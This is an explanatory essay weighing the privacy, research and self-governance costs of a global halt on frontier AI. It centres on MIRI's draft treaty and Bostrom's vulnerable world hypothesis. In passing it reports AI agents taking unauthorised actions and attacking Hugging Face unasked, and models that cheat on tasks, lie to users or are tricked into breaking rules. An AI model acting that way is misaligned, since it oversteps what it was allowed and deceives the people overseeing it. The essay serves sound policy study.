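# The liberty costs of enforcing a global AI halt, weighed against the catastrophe it would prevent

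## What a global AI halt is and which liberties it would restrict

A global AI halt would use law, and stronger means if necessary, to stop developers everywhere from advancing the general capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) until the world met safety conditions set in advance. In most versions, people could keep using existing AI systems. Supporters of a halt expect that companies, if they continue as they are, will eventually build superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) and that nobody will be able to control it. Many of them think human extinction would be the likely result. Some opponents think the danger is exaggerated. Others take it seriously but still object because enforcement would require monitoring computers and researchers, limiting who may compute and publish what, and giving an authority the power to act across borders.

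### How companies make frontier AI, and where a halt could take hold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, determine what output it gives for any input. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. Running the finished model to answer a user's question is called inference, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took.

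In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir, who studies international relations at Deakin University, lists data, algorithms, computing power and talent as the inputs to AI development. Data is hard for enforcers to control, since much of it is text that anyone can copy from the web. Computing power is easier to control.

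The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips carry out. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the seconds they run, reduced somewhat because chips rarely work at full speed. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, gives a figure of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, at $10,000 each, for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. An A100 can do about 3 × 10^14 operations per second. If all 25,000 ran for a hundred days at a third of that speed, they did about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on hardware worth $250 million. An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds and how long they have run can use the same calculation to find the most training that could have happened there, without reading any code.

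Very few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the advanced ones, according to somewhat old figures from PauseAI. TSMC depends on lithography machines that cost about $200 million each and that only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory. A government or treaty body that controlled one of these stages of production could count chips as they leave the factory and decide who gets them.

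*2028* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes access to chips as the most important ingredient of AI and notes that the US government already limits China's supply. Amir points out that within a year of tighter controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which Washington had wanted to prevent. PauseAI estimates that SMIC is about three years behind and has low yields. This evidence suggests that chip controls delay a determined state without stopping it, so they would work better for a halt of a few years than for one with no end date.

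Algorithms, the methods of training, are a weaker point of control. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. The best-known case is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Some improvements don't involve training. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, did better partly because it spent longer reasoning before it answered. A ceiling on training compute would therefore protect less each year unless the halt also restricted methods, which are information that anyone can copy. PauseAI concedes that software is harder to control than hardware, but answers that states have banned information before, citing child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to make, distribute or possess. A similar ban on possessing AI methods would restrict what people may keep on their own disks.

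Most of the researchers who know how to train a frontier model work for a small number of known employers. A government could therefore inspect those employers, protect whistleblowers, and ban or supervise restricted research, meaning the work on AI and chips that a halt would cover. Chip controls would already restrict some of this work, because researchers need many chips to test an idea at full scale. But a government cannot take back what researchers already know. Amir writes that knowledge that has spread "cannot be uninvented".

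### Halts, pauses, moratoria and slowdowns

People have used "pause" to mean anything from a break of a few months to a permanent ban. Forecasters and campaigners worried about AI debated a pause in 2023 but could not agree on what the word meant, according to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* in Astral Codex Ten.

A full global halt binds everyone, because a dangerous system in one country endangers all the others, and it lasts until the world meets certain conditions, however long that takes. The draft treaty described in the *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California would impose this kind of halt. Both features matter for liberty, because worldwide reach requires some means of dealing with states that refuse, and the lack of an end date requires powers that could last for decades.

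A short pause lasts weeks or months. The standard objection is that it creates a compute overhang. Chipmakers would keep improving their hardware during the pause, and companies could then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually, with less chance to catch mistakes. According to Alexander, the organisers of the 2023 debate could find nobody to argue for a plain six-month pause.

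Companies have begun to take short breaks voluntarily. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July, in one of which a model took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*). Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These pauses did not restrict the freedom of anyone outside the companies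 and required no enforcement.

A national moratorium on data centres, the buildings that house the chips, would stop new construction in one country. Existing chips would keep running, and companies could build elsewhere. The moratorium would restrict what owners may do with land and capital, much as planning law does, and the legislature that passed it could repeal it.

In a coordinated slowdown, developers or governments agree to continue development, but more slowly or only after certain checks are passed. Amodei's proposals are of this kind. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By late November he wanted legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five elements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from moving on to its own successor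 without human involvement, and a power for regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. That power could stop a company for as long as it failed the test, but it would be a national law, and any company that passed could continue.

Most current proposals are for pauses, moratoria or slowdowns. A halt would leave existing AI in use and have conditions for ending. Amir is right that few credible voices want to freeze all AI everywhere and forever, but that is not an argument against a halt of this kind.

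There are also intermediate cases. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year stop built into the chips themselves, which some of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while Washington tries to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. His reason, given in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is that making superintelligence safe will take far longer than the American lead over China lasts. If China were set on racing regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, a fallback that an advocate of a true halt could not accept.

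An argument that applies to one of these measures may not apply to another. The objection that enforcement means tyranny does not apply to a six-week delay that a company chose for itself, and the ease of such a delay is not evidence that a halt would be mild.

### Four liberties

Verification threatens privacy, since parties would use inspections, sensors and intelligence to check that others obey the halt. PauseAI's list of methods includes monitoring electricity use, customs records and, "if financial privacy and banking laws allow", unusual payments for AI hardware. If a man bought a dozen second-hand graphics cards to render films in his garage, his bank might flag the purchase, his power company might flag the bill, and an inspector might come to ask what he is doing. The authorities would then have a file on him even though he had done nothing wrong.

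A halt could also restrict how people use their own computers. One technique PauseAI describes is to install firmware, the low-level software inside a chip, that requires a licence for the chip to run beyond a set number of cycles. On an ordinary graphics card, this could stop a student's animation halfway through because she has no licence. But PauseAI is targeting AI chips and the companies that use them, and MIRI's draft sets its limits to exclude most household use.

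MIRI estimates that one Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip used as a unit for counting other chips, has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so a home computer would need roughly 1,000 to 3,000 years to perform 10^25 operations (FLOP), which is less than GPT-4's training took. For now, then, the halt would not restrict the student, and this will hold as long as dangerous AI needs anywhere near that much computation.

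A halt would put the freedom to research and publish at stake from the first day, whatever the thresholds for chips. Today, a doctoral student who finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute can put her paper online immediately. If a halt restricted such work, she would have to submit it to an agency, which might forbid her to share it or continue the research. Safety researchers could face the same review. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that governments would want to check whether safety research also advanced capabilities, and that this would slow it down.

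A global halt could restrict self-government, both for citizens and for nations. If voters in a middle-sized country elected a party that had promised to train a national model in their own language, a foreign body that they did not choose and could not vote out might refuse permission. In MIRI's draft, that body's governing council would at first consist of the United States and China. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore instead proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both companies and national governments. This would give people everywhere some voice, though the assembly could still overrule a national majority. Alexander doubted that a halt would go this far and thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship. He expected people to turn against a ban once it affected their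 laptops and gaming computers or their country's sovereignty, so the likely failure was a treaty that nobody signed or that did not work.

These burdens would fall immediately on chipmakers, data-centre operators and AI researchers. At first, most other people would notice only the absence of AI systems that companies would otherwise have built, and a decision in which they may have had little part.

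### The political position at the end of 2026

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology figures signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs did not stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that letter, published a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. This proposal was close to a halt, and its end depended on meeting those conditions rather than on a number of months passing.

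In 2026 the debate has mostly been about the pace of AI development. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he had since changed his mind about speed, because AI had begun to help build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack.

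In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

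In Washington a few politicians want more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump has declared his opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, though he also said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that "we have to be careful". (His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general, so the phrase in an American official text need not refer to systems that outdo humans at everything.)

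The United States and China are talking about AI, but the announcements described here put no limit on training. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warnings about incidents, while the Chinese State Council's version says "AI Dialogue" instead (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks includes this.

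No government has adopted a halt. The nearest thing to a compulsory stop was a narrow American order. According to Amir, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic noted at the time that the vulnerability in question could already be reproduced in rival systems.

A real halt would have to cover those rivals too, in every country, for as long as the danger lasted. How much privacy, control over their own machines, freedom of inquiry and self-government would people lose, and could they get them back afterwards? Would that loss be worse than the catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent?

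## The case for a halt enforced through chips, data centres and a research ban

The most detailed plan for a halt of this kind is a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, with notes on each and an appendix on how to find the world's AI chips. The team calls its numbers best guesses that would need further study. Enforcement would focus on AI chips and a fairly small group of experts, and would leave most people's computers alone.

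### Why a 10% risk would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty proposal shares much of this pessimism but rests on a weaker claim, that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

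Supporters of a halt rely on experts' guesses about the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going badly wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Such a disaster need not mean extinction, and most of the survey's respondents put the chance below 10%. Still, when more than a third of the researchers surveyed see at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, governments have good reason to consider strong measures.

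A 10% risk justifies a halt only if nothing milder would remove it. Scher and colleagues think nothing milder would, because they expect companies to build a superintelligence before they learn to align it, which means making its goals match what people want. Engineers can't read a model's goals off its weights or edit them directly. Users can still trick today's models into breaking their makers' rules, and some models cheat on tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent this. Scher and colleagues infer that companies won't be ready for the much harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

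They think licensing or a joint international project wouldn't help, because regulators don't know how to align AI either. They also doubt that companies could hand the problem to AI systems, since early ones might be too weak to solve it and stronger ones might already be dangerous. They admit that they do not fully defend the claim that alignment is so hard, though most of the argument depends on it. Someone who expects companies to solve alignment as part of their normal work will put the risk far below 10%, and for that person licensing might be enough.

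The authors also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

They also have a reason to act early that bears on liberty. As long as no existing model is dangerous to run, governments only need to control training. Once such a model exists, they would have to supervise what people do with it, which is far more invasive. In August 2025 the authors thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. If Amodei is right that AI now helps to build its successors, governments that signed a treaty today might already have to monitor some everyday use of AI, because people could use existing models for restricted research.

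### What people could still train

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that companies already exceed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, and GPT-4 probably took about twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep yielding more capable models from the same compute.

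By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP of training, and governments can't recall those whose weights anyone can download. Under the halt, people could keep using these models but could not train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

A developer would need permission for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, either of whom could refuse. It could use only methods on an approved list. During the run, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities.

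A middle-sized country that wanted a model in its own language would need both signatures for a training run of 10^23 FLOP, even if its parliament had voted unanimously for the project. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less strict on this point. It would count thirty days without a reply as approval, although the agency in charge could extend its review as often as it liked.

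Anyone could train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. The technical body could also allow larger runs, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, unless the United States or China vetoed the exception.

Inspections of training data could threaten privacy, because the data might include medical or bank records. The draft would have inspectors view such data under supervision, log their access and take no copies away. But another clause would have the technical body give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. If an inspector's report described the patients in a hospital's data, both governments would apparently receive that description.

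These limits have not changed since November 2025, and MIRI repeated them in its May 2026 summary. The version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published under the same title in July has almost the same abstract, including their belief that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". But they had expected models trained with 10^24 FLOP to become more capable over time, perhaps much more, so the same ceiling probably allows more capable models now than when they chose it.

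### Finding the chips and keeping watch over them

Limits on training would do little if people could train in secret. The draft would therefore also cap the chips anyone may keep outside supervised facilities at the computing power of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a computing cluster at a well-funded university lab.

The authors justify the number with a calculation. An H100 can do 989 × 10^12 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI training. They assume that a secret developer would use 8-bit numbers and keep the chips busy half the time. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so 16 chips would do 16 × 989 × 10^12, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations per second. To reach 10^22 FLOP they would need

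10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

which is 7.3 days. To reach 10^24 they would need a hundred times as long, or two years. The owner of a legal, unregistered cluster could break the reporting rule in a week, but a banned run would be slow. The table gives the figures of Scher and colleagues for clusters of other sizes, with the time by which they think authorities should have found and registered each one.

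| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The largest clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can see its power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use similar amounts of power and a government could secretly convert one into a data centre.

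Finding small clusters takes more police work. Authorities would search chip sellers' records, interview the people who build and maintain data centres, and pose as chip buyers or sellers in sting operations. They would also pay owners to hand over their chips. The authors think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may become quite difficult to find, and they set the threshold at 16 partly because smaller clusters would be harder still. They estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, some of which could end up in small, hidden clusters. The treaty text gives each country 120 days to move every covered cluster into supervised facilities, but the authors' timetable allows two years for the smallest. In that time, someone with 16 to 100 unregistered chips could finish a banned run.

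Under the proposal, owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is once inspectors had access. A university with 24 H100s in one building would probably have to move them to a supervised site and use them over a network, as cloud computing customers already do. The proposal describes this as not very onerous, but a lab that works with confidential data might have to send it to a site monitored by inspectors.

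Inside the facilities, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and require operators to declare what jobs their chips are doing. They could rerun some of those jobs to check the declarations. If they still couldn't tell whether the chips were obeying the rules, the operator would have to switch them off. Allowing only slow connections between chips would protect users' privacy better, because it could prevent training without inspectors looking at what anyone was computing. Training, at least with the methods of 2025, requires much faster connections than inference does. Military and intelligence data centres might get lighter, more automated checks, which other countries could see as unfair.

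Inspectors would also supervise chip makers, tracking each new AI chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared facility. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could cap the world's yearly output so that no country could build up a stockpile, leave the treaty and race ahead. They would both have to approve any sale of machines for making AI chips.

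### Restricting research

The draft would also restrict research, because better methods can substitute for compute. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but write that a halt would fail without it.

The rules would restrict research on training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. They would also restrict research on training AI across many scattered sites and on improving AI chips and how they are made. Research on medical diagnosis, new drugs, climate models or robots for particular tasks would still be allowed, as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

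A research division within the technical body would sort restricted research into two groups. Scientists could continue "controlled" research under their government's monitoring, but would have to make it available to the division for review. Nobody could do "banned" research, and governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or otherwise help it. This clause binds governments, which would apply it to their citizens through their own laws.

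The doctoral student's method for training models with a tenth of the compute would almost certainly count as a dramatic reduction. If the division banned that line of work, her supervisor couldn't help with her next experiment, and no university could teach the method. She would have to report it through a secure channel so that officials could contain it, even if she had found it by accident. The rules cover improvements, though, so a lecture on the standard methods of 2025 would apparently remain legal.

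The version of the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is stricter than MIRI's November draft. It would restrict any improvement in the methods behind frontier models, however small, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It would cover a researcher who writes programs that reason by fixed rules, although no such program is anywhere near superintelligence. The November draft would leave her free until her approach seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. This narrower rule protects more research, but officials would have to decide what counts as "significant" or "dramatic", often before anyone has tested an idea at full scale.

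Each government would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punishes violations. To check on the governments, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, or who now work in "adjacent areas", and the person's own government could sit in. Officials would track where these people worked, and could place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The stricter version would also track these people's whereabouts. Both versions leave the penalties open but require them to be strong enough to deter violations. The November draft cites the fines and prison terms in America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

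They estimate how many people the checks might concern:

- About 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. The authors added up the 2,708 people credited on six companies' models and allowed for companies that publish no such lists.
- About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.
- Around a million people work for the main companies that make AI chips and chip equipment, though only a few thousand of these may be crucial researchers.
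- Millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face, where people share models, had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million have taken Andrew Ng's online course in machine learning.

The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, but it does not say how close to a restricted topic an "adjacent area" has to be. If the term covered everyone at the top conferences, officials would have to monitor fourteen times as many people as if it covered only those at the top companies.

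Restrictions on research have precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. When the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print the workings of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the US government went to court but later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. American arms-export rules also held back private work on encryption until 1996. That precedent counts partly against a research ban, since encryption now protects ordinary people's messages and payments. The precedents are cited only to show that such rules are possible, not that they work. A gentler example is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work. Governments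 could likewise pay AI researchers to do something else.

Employees would gain one freedom, because governments could no longer enforce contracts that stop people from reporting violations of the treaty. Governments would also have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families.

### The United States and China in charge

The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could act only when both agreed, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. The Council would appoint the Director-General who runs that body and could remove them. The term would be four years, renewable once.

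Scher and colleagues give the two countries this position because they lead in AI and because a treaty with few decision-makers is easier to adapt. Other countries could propose amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Any amendment the Council agreed on would bind every member, so a country could become subject to rules it had not accepted when it joined. The version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would share power more widely, with a council of fifteen that decides most matters by majority. An annual conference, in which each country has one vote, would elect ten of the fifteen. Any member country could block an amendment.

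If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could also change some rules alone, including the training limits, the maximum size of an unsupervised cluster, and the boundary of restricted research. A change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. One official could therefore make a research project illegal in every member country for up to thirty days without the Council's approval.

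If there were credible information about a secret project, the Council could order a "challenge inspection", up to 20 times a year in each country. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they left. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under majority voting, neither could do so alone. The authors expect both countries to rely on their own satellites and spies as well.

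Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that never joined. They would also need permission to sell those countries any other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. These restrictions would give governments a strong reason to join, but could also make ordinary devices scarcer or more expensive for people who had no say in their government's decision.

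The strongest powers would be "protective actions". Any member could act on credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, or was about to, in violation of the treaty. The member would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that it could sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy data centres by military force, in a member country or in one that never joined. It would have to act proportionately, limit harm to civilians where practical, publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the threat as a pretext to annex land or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression.

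The treaty's definitions make the power to attack broader than it looks. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits would count automatically as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country outside the treaty that trained a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 could therefore face an attack, whatever it wanted the model for. The proposal cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article is about armed attacks, and a training run is not one. It also cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that governments already carry out such attacks without a treaty, and it argues that written conditions would make the threat more credible and abuse less likely. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could apparently block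 a finding against itself.

A country could withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Members could still attack it later if it started work on superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues know that governments aren't ready for this, and suggest working up to it in stages. The United States and China would first make joint promises and begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about large training runs, and test inspection methods before agreeing to any ban. The warning channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

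### Who would bear the burden

The authors concede that the plan would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, cost companies money, give up America's lead and risk leaks of sensitive information. They write that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", because a government could misuse its control of data centres, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. They think the current course carries more of this risk. The burden would fall very unevenly.

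| Who | What they could still do | What they would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist with a gaming computer | Use existing open models, and train small ones without telling anyone | Limits on further training of existing models; possible checks on purchases of powerful chips |
| A cloud customer | Use existing AI services and do other permitted computing | Operators who report their customers' jobs to inspectors; slower connections, or a shutdown if inspectors can't verify the chips |
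| A university researcher | Study specialised uses of AI, and train small models freely | Supervision of any large cluster; American and Chinese approval of medium-sized runs; bans on some publishing and teaching; possible interviews and tracking of their employment |
| A chip maker | Make existing AI chips and sell them to members | Inspectors in its factories; a possible cap on output; bans or controls on designing better AI chips; almost no AI chip sales to non-members |
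| A non-member state | Refuse inspectors, and rent computing power in member countries unless members forbid it | No new AI chips from members, and other modern chips only with permission; foreign surveillance; possible sabotage or military attack if it appears to be building superintelligence |

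## The vulnerable world argument for global governance and preventive policing

MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors watch chips, factories and a fairly small group of experts. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that surviving some inventions might take far stronger controls, up to a camera on every person. He writes mostly about technology in general, but his argument helps in judging a halt because it separates dangers that would require watching individuals from those that would require controlling governments and companies.

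Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

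Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

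The US government could then have banned nuclear physics, but it could not have explained the ban without giving away the secret. Physicists who had lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the secret. Scientists abroad would have discovered it on their own. After a few cities had burned, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order would have collapsed and factions would have fought civil wars with nuclear weapons.

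### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
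- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and global governance. He expects even people who are very suspicious of surveillance to accept much more of it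 if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Under this definition, AI could be a black ball without killing everyone.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

In the "easy nukes" case, the danger depends on how many people can cause destruction and how much each can cause. If making one small, bulky bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because a single success would be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

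The danger Bostrom calls "safe first strike" comes from governments with fairly ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have retaliated after a nuclear attack, partly because submarines were so hard to find. Both therefore had a reason not to strike first. Bostrom imagines a technology that made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would then know that whoever attacked first would survive, and fear alone could lead either one to start a war.

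In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is far more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so the same emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. Billions of people each gain a little by burning fuel, and although no single person does much harm, together they ruin the planet. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population to act this way.

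The remaining case is an accident that even careful people would cause. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. They had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. If that calculation had been the wrong one, life on Earth would have ended. Bostrom's clearest example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and continues until the whole planet is converted.

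| Bostrom's example | Who would do the damage | Why | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | Anyone who wants mass destruction | The weapon is easy to make | Preventive policing, in every country |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | A few states or other powerful actors | They gain by acting first | Global governance |
| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Millions or billions of ordinary people | Each gains a little | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
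| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | Responsible scientists | They believe it is safe | More caution and risk assessment, which help only a little |

### Why he turns to policing and governance

Bostrom rejects stopping technology altogether. He thinks it is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential. But he accepts limits on especially dangerous work, such as using lasers to separate uranium isotopes, which could make bomb material cheaper. He also wants people to speed up protective technologies relative to harmful ones, which he calls differential technological development. A halt on general AI would be a limit on dangerous work, but by his reasoning a permanent halt could become a catastrophe if it shut off enough of humanity's future.

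Narrower measures fail in the worst cases. Governments can restrict uranium, but they couldn't restrict a material as common as glass. Deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die. Preventive policing means stopping individuals or small groups before they act, with extremely high reliability. If 8,000 people wanted to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would succeed. The world could survive the loss of eight cities, but it could not survive eight people each releasing a germ that could kill billions.

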